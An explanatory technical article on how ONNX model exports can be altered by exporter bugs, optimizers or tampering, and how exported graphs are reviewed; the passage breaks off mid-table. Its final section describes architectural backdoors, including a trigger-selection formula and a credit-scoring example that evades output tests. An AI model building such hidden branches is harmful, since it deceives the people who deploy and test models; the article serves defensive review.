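# Supply-chain risks in exporting models to ONNX, and how exported graphs are reviewed

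## What an ONNX file contains and why its graph needs checking

Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) is an open file format for trained machine-learning models. A team that has trained a model in a framework such as PyTorch or scikit-learn can convert it to ONNX and run it on a server or phone without installing the framework there. The file describes the model as a computational graph, which lists operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the data that passes between them. The ONNX project is a community effort that focuses on inference, the use of a trained model to make predictions. A program called an exporter writes the file, and another called a runtime loads and executes it.

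Exporting translates a model into the ONNX format, and the result can differ from the original. An exporter may mistranslate an operation, or a later tool may rewrite part of the graph incorrectly. Someone with access to the model code, the tools or the finished file may also add operations on purpose. A model's supply chain is all the code, tools and files it depends on between training and deployment, and reviewing the exported graph is one way to catch errors or tampering introduced there.

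### From checkpoint to graph

Most training frameworks save a model as a checkpoint rather than a graph. A checkpoint often holds only the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, explains PyTorch's recommended method with a small image classifier that has two convolution layers and three fully connected layers. Its checkpoint contains ten tensors (arrays of numbers), a weight and a bias for each layer. The classifier's Python code also applies the ReLU function four times, shrinks the image twice by pooling and reshapes the data once, but the checkpoint contains none of these steps. To use the file, a program must build the model from its Python class and then copy the ten tensors in.

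PyTorch can also save the "entire model" with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. But Inkawhich notes that pickle stores a path to the file that defines the class, not the class itself, so the operations stay in the Python code.

A checksum, a short value computed from a file's bytes, can confirm that the ten tensors are the ones training produced, but it doesn't check what the code does with them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that weights-only files in general shift the trust problem onto the architecture code, which has to come from somewhere else.

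An ONNX exporter identifies the operations that the model code performs and saves them as a graph, together with the weights. The original Python object is not preserved, and scikit-learn's *Model persistence* lists this as a drawback of ONNX. To know what the deployed model computes, one has to inspect the graph, because the Python source describes only what the model was supposed to compute.

### A two-layer network as a graph

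mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* writes out a network small enough to read in full. It takes rows of three numbers and returns two numbers for each row. The graph has four nodes, each of them one use of an operator:

| Node | Operator | Inputs | Output | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemm | X, W1, B1 | Y1 | Multiply X by W1 and add B1 |
| 2 | Relu | Y1 | Y2 | Replace negative values with zero |
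| 3 | Gemm | Y2, W2, B2 | Z | Multiply Y2 by W2 and add B2 |
| 4 | Sigmoid | Z | Out | Squeeze each value into the range 0 to 1 |

As a formula, with σ for the sigmoid function:

$$\text{Out} = \sigma\big(\max(0,\; XW_1 + B_1)\,W_2 + B_2\big)$$

W1 holds twelve numbers, B1 four, W2 eight and B2 two, so the network has 26 trained numbers in all.

Suppose an exporter loses the second node and connects Y1 straight to the third. Y1 and Y2 have the same shape, so the graph still fits together and still runs. All 26 numbers are intact and a checksum of the weights still matches. But two matrix multiplications with nothing between them collapse into one:

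$$\text{Out} = \sigma\big(X(W_1W_2) + B_1W_2 + B_2\big)$$

The network is now a linear model followed by a sigmoid, so a single layer could compute the same function. This is about the simplest example of a graph error that leaves the weights correct.

### The parts of the file

Those four nodes sit inside several layers of structure. The outermost layer is the model, which under the ONNX specification holds the main graph, the format version, the name and version of the tool that wrote the file, a list of operator sets, any reusable functions and free-form metadata.

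The graph lists its inputs, outputs, nodes and initializers. Initializers are constant tensors, usually the trained weights (W1, B1, W2 and B2 in the example). Nodes connect through shared names, so node 2 takes node 1's output by listing Y1 as an input. Each node output needs a unique name and the connections must not form a loop, so a reviewer can trace any output back to the inputs and constants behind it. Node labels don't help with this because they are optional and purely diagnostic, and a node labelled "dropout" may call any operator.

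If an initializer has the same name as a graph input, its value is only a default, and a runtime may let the calling program supply a different one.

Nodes also carry attributes, which are settings that stay fixed while the model runs. Gemm has four, which scale its terms or transpose its matrices. An attribute can hold a whole tensor, so a tool that hashes only the initializers can miss constants stored in attributes.

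**Opset imports and domains.** An ONNX file's opset imports determine which definition applies to an operator name such as "Gemm". Each import pairs a domain, the namespace an operator belongs to, with a version number. The ONNX project's introduction to the format gives the example of Add, whose definition changed in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14. A graph that imports version 15 uses the definition from version 14, while a graph that imports version 12 uses the one from version 7. Changing the imported version can therefore change what a node does, even if the node itself is not edited.

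The standard has two domains: `ai.onnx` for general tensor mathematics and neural networks, and `ai.onnx.ml` for older methods such as tree ensembles. Vendors and users can add their own domains, and often have to, because the ONNX project accepts a new standard operator only if a model that people can inspect needs it and at least one well-known framework implements it. Operators used only in private models stay custom, so an unfamiliar domain in a commercial model is not evidence of tampering. It does mean that part of the model's behavior is defined outside the file.

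ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* shows how much of a model's computation can lie outside the operators listed in its graph. The graph records a custom operator's name, connections and attributes, but the operator's code is in a separate library, which the loading program registers with the runtime. One example in the guide wraps an entire digit-recognition model in a single node. The wrapped model is in the format of a different inference engine, OpenVINO, and its data is packed into the node's attributes, so a list of the graph's operators would show one entry for the whole model.

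The operators If, Loop and Scan store further graphs, called subgraphs, in their attributes. An If node has two subgraphs and runs one of them depending on a condition. Both can read values from the surrounding graph. A tool that lists only top-level nodes will show the If node but not the contents of either branch.

A model can define model-local functions, which are reusable groups of nodes that other nodes call like operators. The specification lets a runtime substitute its own implementation of a function, typically a faster one, and use the stored definition only as a fallback. The nodes a reviewer reads in the function body may therefore not be the ones that execute.

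**External data files.** ONNX files use protobuf, a general-purpose format for structured data with a 2 GB size limit. Larger models usually keep their tensors in separate files, as ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models* explains. The `.onnx` file then stores a relative path for each tensor and, if needed, a position and length. ONNX's *External Data* lists a checksum of the external file as optional. A checksum of the `.onnx` file alone covers the operations but may leave out the weights.

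Some of the metadata in an ONNX file is useful for review. The PyTorch exporter can attach to each node the line of Python code that produced it, so a reviewer can trace an odd-looking node back to its source. But metadata has no effect on the calculation, and anyone who can edit the nodes can also edit the metadata.

### The format and the runtime

An ONNX file does nothing until a runtime loads it. The specification does not fix how the runtime works, so a runtime may interpret the graph node by node, translate it into machine code, or be a piece of hardware. The specification does define the expected result. A graph describes a computation without side effects, and the same input should give the same output unless the graph contains random-number operators.

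The runtime has to keep the model stateless, and custom operators can break this. For example, ONNX Runtime's guide suggests wrapping a convolution in a custom operator that caches its inputs and outputs to manage state.

The graph that executes is often not the graph in the file either, so a reviewer who has approved the file may not have seen exactly what will run. ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime, rewrites the graph each time a program opens a session, and by default it applies every level of optimization. For example, it may merge an addition into the convolution before it, turning two nodes into one. Its basic rewrites preserve the meaning of the graph, but a few of the more aggressive ones, for language models such as BERT, are approximations. ONNX Runtime's developers measured the effect of these approximations on a question-answering test and found almost no difference in score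 (87.05 versus 87.03), though this result covers only one model and one test.

### Why ONNX has a reputation for safety

scikit-learn's guide calls ONNX the "most secure option" for storing its models. The comparison is mainly with pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and *PickleBall* (2025) describes the format as permitting nearly arbitrary operations while a program loads it. Researchers have found numerous malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the large public site for sharing models. Merely opening such a file can be enough to run an attacker's code.

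When a runtime loads an ONNX file, it reads the operator names and looks up each one in its own code. Standard operators do arithmetic on tensors and do not start programs or open network connections. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that this limited set of operators makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, but they note that external libraries can add to the set.

The vocabulary provides the protection, and storing a model as a graph or as plain data would not be enough. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a computational graph in protobuf, but TensorFlow's developers warn that loading untrusted models in this format is insecure. Keras, another framework, describes models in JSON, a plain-text data format. Digregorio and colleagues still found that a crafted Keras file could make the loader run a system command, even with "safe mode" switched on.

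They also noted in 2025 that ONNX's documentation made no explicit security claims. ONNX (2026) now makes some narrow claims in a security statement. The project aims for memory-safe parsing of untrusted files, meaning that a malformed file should not corrupt the memory of the program reading it. The statement excludes attacks that exhaust memory or processing time, as well as running untrusted models in the project's reference runtime. scikit-learn's guide, which praises ONNX, also recommends running models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, because ONNX can represent arbitrary computations.

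All of these claims concern the computer that runs the model, not whether the model's predictions are right. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to monitor the requests a running model makes to the operating system. It caught every class of attack in their tests, with close to no false alarms across 77,974 models from Hugging Face. But they counted only attacks on the host computer and explicitly left attacks on predictions out of scope. An attacker could, for example, add a few standard nodes to a credit-scoring model so that it approves any application containing a certain value. Those nodes only compare and select numbers, so they request nothing unusual from the operating system, and the file loads as safely as before.

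### Where the graph can change

Five places matter between the model's source code and a prediction.

The first is the model code. Even an exporter that works perfectly will translate a leftover debugging step, or a branch that a colleague planted, into the graph.

The next step is the exporter, which may have no exact ONNX equivalent for an operation or may contain a bug, or an attacker may have tampered with it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, warns that a compromised build pipeline can reinsert malicious logic during export even after a team has repaired the model.

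Many teams then run an optimizer or compiler to make the model smaller or faster. ONNX Runtime can save its optimized graph to disk, and its stronger optimizations replace standard operators with internal ones outside the ONNX standard. The saved file may therefore look quite unlike the original export for ordinary reasons. The same survey argues that supply-chain checks have to cover compiler outputs too, because a clean export is little evidence that the file produced by the next tool is also clean.

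The fourth step is storage and download. Someone may upload the wrong version or pair a graph with another model's external data file, and anyone with write access can edit the graph or the data file. OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) describes a weakness in ONNX's own download function. The function normally warns users before it fetches a model from an unofficial source, but in versions up to 1.20.1 the option `silent=True` suppressed both the warnings and the confirmation prompts. A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but it does not reveal earlier changes.

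Finally, the program that loads an ONNX file affects what the model computes, so two programs can get different results from byte-identical files. The loading program sets the optimization level, registers the libraries behind any custom operators, and may override initializers that the file exposes as inputs.

Accidents and deliberate changes can happen at all five places and may look alike in the file, but they behave differently under testing. The lost Relu node in the example affects every input that produces a negative value in the first layer, so comparing the exported model with the original on a handful of ordinary inputs would probably expose it. Some accidents are harder to find because they affect only unusual input sizes or extreme values. Someone who adds a hidden branch, or backdoor, deliberately chooses conditions that will escape the tests. The branch can stay inactive on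 everything a tester is likely to try and respond only to a trigger, an input pattern picked in advance.

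## How exporters and optimizers change a graph by accident

An exported graph nearly always contains operations that nobody wrote. Most are there because PyTorch and ONNX have different operators, so the exporter has to express PyTorch's in terms of ONNX's. Bugs in exporters and optimizers can also leave nodes that look much like these harmless ones, and a reviewer needs to know roughly what the tools do to tell them apart. PyTorch's exporter is the most useful one to follow, because 89% of the 92 Hugging Face users surveyed in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) built models in PyTorch.

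### From Python code to ONNX nodes

A developer exports a model by calling `torch.onnx.export` with the model and some example inputs. According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), the exporter then captures the model, translates it to ONNX, and optimizes the result.

A separate component, `torch.export`, captures the model by working through its code ahead of time and producing a graph of the tensor operations without the surrounding Python. This intermediate graph is called an ExportedProgram. Its operators come from ATen, PyTorch's internal library of tensor operations, and are more uniform than Python code. For example, `x + y` and `torch.add(x, y)` both become `aten.add.Tensor`. The operators are also "functional", meaning they never overwrite their inputs, so a line that changes a tensor in place becomes an operation that produces a new tensor.

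Most of Python's control flow and data structures disappear at this stage. In one of PyTorch's examples, a small network takes a tensor, a dictionary holding a second tensor and a list holding a third. The exported graph has three tensor inputs. A Python loop over twelve layers becomes twelve layers in a row, and an `if` that depends on a configuration setting leaves only the branch the setting selected.

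Branches that depend on the data can survive, but the developer has to write them with special functions such as `torch.cond`, which chooses between two branches while the model runs. Version 2.11 of PyTorch added ONNX export for the corresponding loop function, `while_loop`. An If or Loop node in an exported graph therefore often traces back to an explicit call that a reviewer can search for in the source. (A translation rule can also introduce one.)

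`torch.export` also records the input sizes for which its simplifications hold. The entry `s0: VR[2, int_oo]`, for example, means that a dimension must be at least 2. If that dimension is the batch size, a single row falls outside the range, so anyone who plans to send the model one row at a time should test that case.

In the translation stage, the exporter replaces each ATen operator with one or more ONNX nodes. Then it optimizes the result by precomputing whatever depends only on constants and removing redundant parts. Jajal and colleagues give an example of how a single call grows along the way, a model that finds the largest value in each row with `torch.max`:

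| Stage | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| Python source | One call to `torch.max` along a dimension |
| After capture | One ATen operator, `aten.max.dim` |
| After translation | Two ONNX nodes, ReduceMax and ArgMax |
| After optimization | Possibly ReduceMax alone, if nothing uses the positions |

`torch.max` returns both the largest value and its position, and ONNX has no single operator for that. A reviewer who compares the graph with the source code will therefore find a legitimate ArgMax that does not appear in it.

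### One script, several exporters

The same export script can produce quite different graphs under different versions of PyTorch. PyTorch's *torch.onnx* documentation describes the older exporter, built on a system called TorchScript, as running the model once and exporting the recorded trace. If the code contained an ordinary Python `if` that depended on the data, the trace recorded only the branch the example input took, and the exported model followed that branch for every input.

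| PyTorch version | Change to ONNX export |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | Optimization on by default |
| 2.9 | The `torch.export`-based exporter becomes the default |
| 2.10 | Automatic fallback to the old exporter off by default |
| 2.11 (March 2026) | Fallback option removed |

PyTorch 2.9 changed the default exporter, so scripts that didn't name one moved to the new exporter without being edited. With the fallback option on, PyTorch switched to the old exporter whenever the new one failed, so a small edit to the model could change which exporter was used. PyTorch turned fallback off by default in 2.10 and removed it in 2.11, explaining that it had "produced different models" and hidden errors in the new exporter. A team's own script can still catch the error and call the old exporter, so reviewers should check the script for this.

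The newest release is version 2.15, which PyTorch (2026) announced on October 28. Its list of main features includes no change to ONNX export.

Even the current exporter can capture a model in more than one way. If the developer supplies an ExportedProgram, the exporter uses it unchanged. Otherwise it calls `torch.export` in non-strict mode, then in strict mode if that fails. It makes sense to keep the PyTorch version, export script and export log with the ONNX file, because without them nobody can tell which method the exporter used.

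### Where unwritten operations and constants come from

**Example arguments.** The exporter turns each tensor in the example inputs into an input of the graph and makes any other argument a fixed part of the model. Suppose a bank's fraud model takes a table of transactions and a threshold, and the developer exports it with the threshold set to the Python number 0.5. The graph will have one input, the table, and 0.5 will be a constant inside it. Even if 0.5 was only a test value, the deployed model will keep using it, whatever threshold the bank later chooses.

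Comparing outputs may not catch this mistake. If the tester runs the original model with the same example arguments, both models use a threshold of 0.5 and their outputs agree. The tester has to try a different threshold to discover that the exported model has no input for it.

By default, the exporter also fixes every input and output shape to match the example, so a model exported with a 2-by-2 tensor accepts only 2-by-2 tensors. To allow other sizes, a developer has to declare which dimensions may vary, but even then `torch.export` can tie the graph to a size used during capture. In version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) added an experimental way to declare dimensions that prevents this silent specialization. With this method, the export stops with an error if the code branches on such a dimension. That is probably an improvement for reviewers, since a failed export is much easier to notice than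 a graph that is correct for only one batch size.

Some layers behave differently in training and in use. Dropout, for example, randomly sets values to zero during training and does nothing afterwards. PyTorch's maintainers have deprecated the export option that controlled this and tell developers to set the mode on the model before exporting. Someone who forgets may export a graph that contains random operations.

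**Custom translation tables.** A developer can override the exporter's rule for any PyTorch operator by passing a `custom_translation_table`, which maps the operator to a function that builds the replacement graph. This is useful for operators that the exporter doesn't support or translates badly. But some nodes then come from a rule in the export script, so the model's source code and PyTorch's code may not fully explain the graph. A mistake in that rule affects every place where the model uses the operator.

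Before version 2.11, a table could hold several functions for one operator, such as one for decimal numbers and one for true/false values. The exporter chose between them by input type. Each operator now has a single function, so a reviewer has less to work out. A custom table also makes it easy to add operations on purpose.

**Constant folding** is an optimization that computes the parts of a graph that depend only on constants in advance and stores the results. If a model multiplies a weight matrix by 0.1 before using it, the optimized graph may contain the scaled matrix as an initializer and no multiplication node. The predictions are the same, but the stored matrix no longer matches the checkpoint, so a checksum comparison of the weights would fail even though nobody tampered with the model.

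**Fusion.** Optimizers also merge neighbouring nodes. A common case in image models is a convolution followed by batch normalization, which rescales the convolution's outputs with statistics collected during training. Once training is over, both steps are linear. Write the convolution as $y = Wx + b$ and the normalization as

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are trained numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a single convolution with new weights:

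$$W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,W, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

If we ignore ε, the two original nodes for a channel with W = 4, b = 1, γ = 3, μ = 3, σ² = 4 and β = 1 calculate 1.5 × (4x + 1 − 3) + 1, which is 6x − 2. The fused node stores 6 and −2, neither of which is in the checkpoint. The optimizer has removed one node and changed the weights of the other, but the function is the same. A reviewer would next check whether the optimizer did this algebra correctly.

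### Tracing a node back to its source line

The source line is one of five metadata fields that PyTorch's exporter attaches to a node. With PyTorch's own examples, they are:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `namespace` | Path through the model's modules to the operation | `__main__.SimpleAddModel/add: aten.add.Tensor` |
| `pkg.torch.onnx.class_hierarchy` | Classes along that path | `['__main__.SimpleAddModel', 'aten.add.Tensor']` |
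| `pkg.torch.onnx.name_scopes` | Names along that path | `['', 'add']` |
| `pkg.torch.onnx.fx_node` | The captured operation, its arguments and its number of users | A call to `torch.ops.aten.cat.default` with three tensors |
| `pkg.torch.onnx.stack_trace` | File, line number and code, if available | `simpleadd.py`, line 7: `return torch.add(x, y)` |

Suppose a reviewer wants to know why a graph contains ArgMax and selects the node in Netron, a graph viewer. Its `fx_node` entry shows `aten.max.dim`, and a nearby ReduceMax has the same entry, so both nodes came from one captured operation. The stack trace gives the line that called `torch.max`. The reviewer opens that source file, in the version the team exported from, and checks that the line exists and belongs in the model. A script can trace every node to its source line and compare that line with the repository, leaving a person to review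 the nodes that have no source line or whose line doesn't match.

Inputs, outputs and initializers have metadata too. An initializer's metadata may include its original name, such as `fc1.weight`, making it easy to find the matching tensor in the checkpoint. Another field can distinguish trained parameters from buffers (stored values that training does not adjust directly, such as the running mean in batch normalization) and from constant tensors. An output may be labeled `BUFFER_MUTATION`, which indicates that the PyTorch model changed one of its buffers during the calculation. A reviewer who expected a classifier to return only its scores would want to know why it has this extra output.

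Much of an exported model's layout now exists only in metadata. PyTorch developers usually build a network from nested modules. PyPI's *Experimental tools for converting PyTorch models to ONNX* explains that an early version of the new exporter produced a flat graph and kept the module structure as metadata instead of ONNX functions, because existing tools handled functions poorly. If someone strips the metadata, a reviewer sees a long list of nodes with little indication of which ones form a layer.

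A company may have good reasons to strip source metadata from an exported graph, since the stack traces in it reveal file names and lines of private code. An optimizer may also drop the metadata when it merges nodes, so missing metadata is only weak evidence of tampering. An attacker can copy a harmless source line onto an added node, so metadata that looks right is also weak evidence that the graph is safe. A reviewer who has the source code can get more reliable metadata by exporting the model again in a trusted environment.

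### Comparing outputs

Source lines can explain why a node exists, but they don't establish that the translation is correct. To test that, developers usually run the original and exported models on the same inputs and compare the results. PyTorch's exporter does this with ONNX Runtime when the developer sets `verify=True`. The option is off by default, and its documentation doesn't state how large a difference the check accepts.

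Some difference is normal. Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation, and a fused or reordered calculation rounds in different places. A tester therefore sets a tolerance, often as a combination of an absolute limit and a relative one. For an original output a and an exported output b:

$$|a-b| \le t_{\text{abs}} + t_{\text{rel}}\,|a|$$

Here $t_{\text{abs}}$ matters most for outputs near zero, and $t_{\text{rel}}$ lets the permitted difference grow with the size of the output.

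There is no standard value for either. Jajal and colleagues used an absolute limit of 10⁻⁷, which they took from PyTorch's exporter at the time. NNSmith, a tool that generates random models for testing, allowed 10⁻³. The first limit is strict for the 32-bit numbers that most models use. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an output in that range has to match exactly to pass.

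A loose limit on output differences can hide real errors, particularly when the model ends with a function that compresses its outputs. The sigmoid of 10 is about 0.99995 and the sigmoid of 12 is about 0.99999. If an exporter bug changed the value before the sigmoid from 10 to 12, the final outputs would differ by only 0.00004, which is well within a limit of 10⁻³. It is better to also compare the values before the last function. PyTorch's `compute_values` method returns any named intermediate value in the exported model, so a tester can also step through the graph to find the first place where the two versions differ.

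Another method, `call_reference`, runs the exported model in a reference backend instead of ONNX Runtime. If the reference result matches PyTorch and ONNX Runtime's doesn't, the fault is more likely to be in the runtime than in the export. The developer can also save the ExportedProgram and export a second time with `optimize=False`, which gives two more points at which to compare. (PyTorch describes constant folding as always enabled, so the second export may not be completely unoptimized.)

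The choice of inputs matters at least as much as the tolerance. Random inputs may never run the part of an image model that handles overlapping objects. A sensible test set includes real data, several batch sizes, the smallest and largest permitted shapes, and extreme values. Testing with these inputs can expose many accidental changes, but probably not a hidden trigger.

### What studies of converters found

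Jajal and colleagues also studied how exporters fail, using 200 closed GitHub bug reports, 100 for PyTorch's exporter and 100 for tf2onnx, which converts TensorFlow models. They collected the reports in 2023, so the PyTorch half covers the older exporter and is now mostly of historical interest.

The stage that replaces framework operations with ONNX operators accounted for 148 of the 200 failures (74%), and graph optimization accounted for another 19. The converter crashed in 112 cases (56%) and produced a "wrong model", meaning a valid ONNX file that computes the wrong thing, in 65 (33%).

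The last group matters most for review because a wrong model, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed. Of the 65 wrong models, 30 came from mishandled types, such as those of operators or tensors, 13 from errors in the converter's algorithms and 11 from incorrect shapes. Across all symptoms, tf2onnx had three times as many algorithmic errors as PyTorch's exporter, mostly in its optimizations. Jajal and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ONNX team maintains tf2onnx, while PyTorch's own engineers maintain the PyTorch exporter and may better understand what an optimization does to a model.

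These percentages cover only bugs that someone noticed, reported and fixed. A slightly wrong prediction is easier to miss than a crash, so the true share of wrong models may well be higher than 33%.

The same researchers also converted models themselves to find out how often conversion goes wrong. They began with 1,761 real models from Hugging Face that had both a PyTorch and a TensorFlow version, and used NNSmith to generate 3,544 synthetic ones. After each successful conversion, they ran the original and converted models and applied the 10⁻⁷ limit. They report mismatched outputs in 20 of 1,605 real models (about 1%) and 320 of 3,544 synthetic ones (9%).

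The second figure understates the problem for synthetic models, because most of them never reached the comparison:

| Synthetic models | tf2onnx | PyTorch's exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,820 | 1,724 |
| Failed to convert | 800 | 2 |
| Converted but did not load in ONNX Runtime | 757 | 741 |
| Compared | 263 | 981 |
| Outputs differed | 220 | 100 |

Of the models that Jajal and colleagues could compare, 84% differed after conversion with tf2onnx and 10% with PyTorch's exporter. Because the limit was so strict, some of these differences may be ordinary rounding. Still, the gap between real and synthetic models is what one would expect when developers test their software on popular architectures. A team exporting a standard image classifier has less to worry about than one exporting an unusual custom network.

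The mismatched and the correct models used almost the same operators, so particular operators don't seem to be to blame. The models differed in the order of their operators. Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained a sequence of operators that also appeared in another mismatched model and never in a correct one. The researchers reduced these sequences to shared cores of three to five operators. They did not test the sequences on their own, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that checking a converter one operator at a time will miss some of its faults. The converters' own test models shared only 37 sequences with the mismatched ones.

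A successful conversion is also weak evidence that another model with the same architecture will convert. In tf2onnx, 183 checkpoints of the language model T5 converted and ran correctly, but 56 failed to convert and others failed in Hugging Face's own export code. Jajal and colleagues could not explain the difference.

FetaFix (2025), by Louloudakis, Rajan and two co-authors, tries to automatically locate and repair faults in models converted between frameworks. It compares a model before and after conversion and looks for the cause in places such as preprocessing, parameters, tensor shapes and graph structure. It does not examine what happens when an optimizer rewrites the converted file.

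### Faults in the ONNX Optimizer

Two of the same researchers, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), took up that question next in *DiTOX* (their testing system was earlier called OODTE). They tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool from the ONNX project that rewrites ONNX files to make them smaller or faster. Another popular tool, ONNX Simplifier, is based on it. The ONNX Optimizer is separate from the optimization inside PyTorch's exporter and from the one ONNX Runtime performs when it loads a model, so a single model may go through all three.

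The optimizer has 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change. Fusion passes merge nodes, elimination passes remove unnecessary ones, and rewrite passes alter the graph in other ways, such as by changing an input's data type. Only fusion and elimination passes run by default.

Louloudakis and Rajan took 130 models from the ONNX Model Hub, the project's public collection: 93 image classifiers, 30 models that detect or outline objects, and 7 text models. Many are the same architecture saved under different opset versions, so the sample covers fewer than 130 architectures. They optimized each model with the default passes, then ran the original and optimized files in ONNX Runtime on standard datasets, including 5,500 images for the vision models.

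Their test for classifiers was strict. They took each model's most likely labels, up to the top ten, and compared the order with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five labels form ten pairs. If the optimized model swaps the fourth and fifth, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 0.8. Any value below 1 counted as a difference. For detection models they also measured how much the predicted boxes overlapped with the original model's, and for generated text they compared the wording.

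With the default passes, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 of the 130 cases (9.2%). Outputs changed in 34 cases (26%): 28 classifiers, 5 detection models and one text model, GPT-2, where the difference was negligible. The other text models gave identical results, but most passes left them unchanged, so this is weak evidence of the optimizer's reliability on text models.

The classifiers' first choice never changed, so a team that checked only the top prediction would have noticed nothing. Most differences further down the ranking were tiny. In six of the twelve affected architectures, the top ten differed on 0.02% of images, or about one in 5,500. The largest effect was in a version of the image classifier ResNet50, where the top five differed on 2% of images and the top ten on 13%.

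Louloudakis and Rajan treat all of these as faults, arguing that the passes don't change numerical precision and should leave outputs unchanged. That seems too strong, because fusion changes where rounding occurs, which can swap two labels with nearly equal scores. One image in 5,500 could easily be such a case. A 13% rate and the results for YOLOv3, an object detector, are harder to dismiss. YOLOv3 detected almost the same objects, but its boxes overlapped with the original ones by only about 85% on average. A misplaced box could matter a good deal to a system that has to judge how far away a pedestrian is.

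To find which pass caused a problem, their system applies each pass separately to the original model, runs the result and compares its output with the original's. If only the version with pass 12 gives different labels, pass 12 is the likely cause. The system does the same for crashes and for files that the optimizer writes but ONNX Runtime cannot run.

This revealed 15 faults, 14 of them new, in nine optimizer passes and in the optimizer's general code. Twelve caused crashes, two changed outputs and one left unused initializers in the file. Louloudakis and Rajan reported all of them to the developers, who acknowledged the reports.

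One of the two faults that changed outputs was in `fuse_bn_into_conv`, the pass that performs the batch-normalization algebra described earlier. In EfficientNet-Lite4, an image classifier, the pass should have produced one convolution with adjusted weights. Instead, it wrote out the normalization formula as several nodes, and some predicted labels changed. A reviewer would have seen unexplained arithmetic nodes after a convolution, where the optimizer was supposed to reduce the number of nodes. In RetinaNet, an object detector, the same pass added a duplicate initializer, and ONNX Runtime could not run the resulting file.

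The other fault, which involved no particular pass, was that the optimizer silently upgraded older files from version 3 of the ONNX format to version 4. This changed the outputs of many models that use opsets 7 to 9. About 41% of the models on the hub use these opsets. Louloudakis and Rajan did not establish why this happened. One possible explanation is that the format version influences which weights a runtime treats as constants, and therefore which further optimizations it applies. If so, the graph could look the same to a reviewer and still run differently.

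Testing passes one at a time can miss faults that appear only when one pass changes the graph in a way that another handles badly. Louloudakis and Rajan ran the default passes together, which can reveal that such a fault exists, but they did not test other orders because there are far too many. The problem is smaller for a team with one model to release, which can keep the file from before optimization, run the exact sequence of passes it intends to use, and compare the two files on its own data.

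## How hidden branches get into an exported model

An architectural backdoor is stored in a model's operations and connections rather than in its trained weights. In an ONNX file, it consists of valid nodes that have no effect until the trigger appears in the input.

The simplest version has three parts: a detector that checks the input for the trigger, a changed result that the attacker wants the model to return, and a connection that selects between the changed result and the normal one. Let f(x) be the normal model, c(x) the changed result, and d(x) a detector that gives 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Then

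$$\text{output}(x) = (1-d(x))\,f(x) + d(x)\,c(x)$$

Suppose a credit-scoring model scores an applicant 0.31 and the attacker wants 0.95. Without the trigger, the output is 1 × 0.31 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.31. With the trigger, it is 0 × 0.31 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

If the detector is perfect, ordinary inputs get exactly the normal score, so comparing outputs on them won't reveal the branch, even at the strictest tolerance.

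The formula needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition. ONNX's If node can do the same job, as can its Where operator, which picks each value from one of two tensors. Some backdoors add a quantity that is zero unless the trigger is present. Searching a graph for If nodes therefore finds only some hidden branches.

### From one checkerboard to any trigger

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues described the first backdoor of this kind, which they presented in 2023 at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. They altered one pooling layer of an image classifier and connected it directly to the input image. When a small checkerboard appeared in the corner of the image, the altered layer added large values to the network's internal calculation and ruined the prediction.

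On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of 50 backdoored models classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly, but only 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. A clean model classified 81.4% of ordinary images and 77.8% of images with the checkerboard correctly.

The altered layer needed a direct connection to the input because it could not detect the checkerboard once the input had passed through several layers with unknown weights. A reviewer can therefore look for a path from the input that skips most of the network, although many legitimate models have such shortcuts too.

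The architectural backdoor survived retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded all the weights and retrained the network on a different task, face recognition. This removed two older backdoors that were stored in the weights, but the architectural one still cut accuracy about eightfold because its detector had no weights.

This first design had serious limits. The attacker could make a prediction wrong but could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. The detector also responded weakly to some ordinary images, and in some versions the network learned during training to cancel it out.

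In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) searched automatically for a small architecture that was unusually easy to fool, rather than adding a detector to an existing one. The candidates were built from ordinary convolutions, pooling and shortcuts. A separate network then generated a trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 81.51% of the time against the architecture they found and 59.73% of the time against ResNet18, a standard design, so normal networks share part of the weakness. The architecture has no extra branch for a reviewer to find.

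In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed most of the limits of the original design, which they say also relied on operations that ONNX did not support. They built logic gates out of ordinary arithmetic. Gates can be combined into any yes-or-no test, so an attacker can choose both the pattern a detector responds to and the model's answer. A computer search found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic gate from four operations, so listing every suspicious arrangement of nodes in advance is probably hopeless.

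Langford and colleagues published the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, in 2025. They sort architectural backdoors partly by the route that the detector's signal takes through the network:

| Route | How the signal travels | What it probably looks like in a graph |
|---|---|---|
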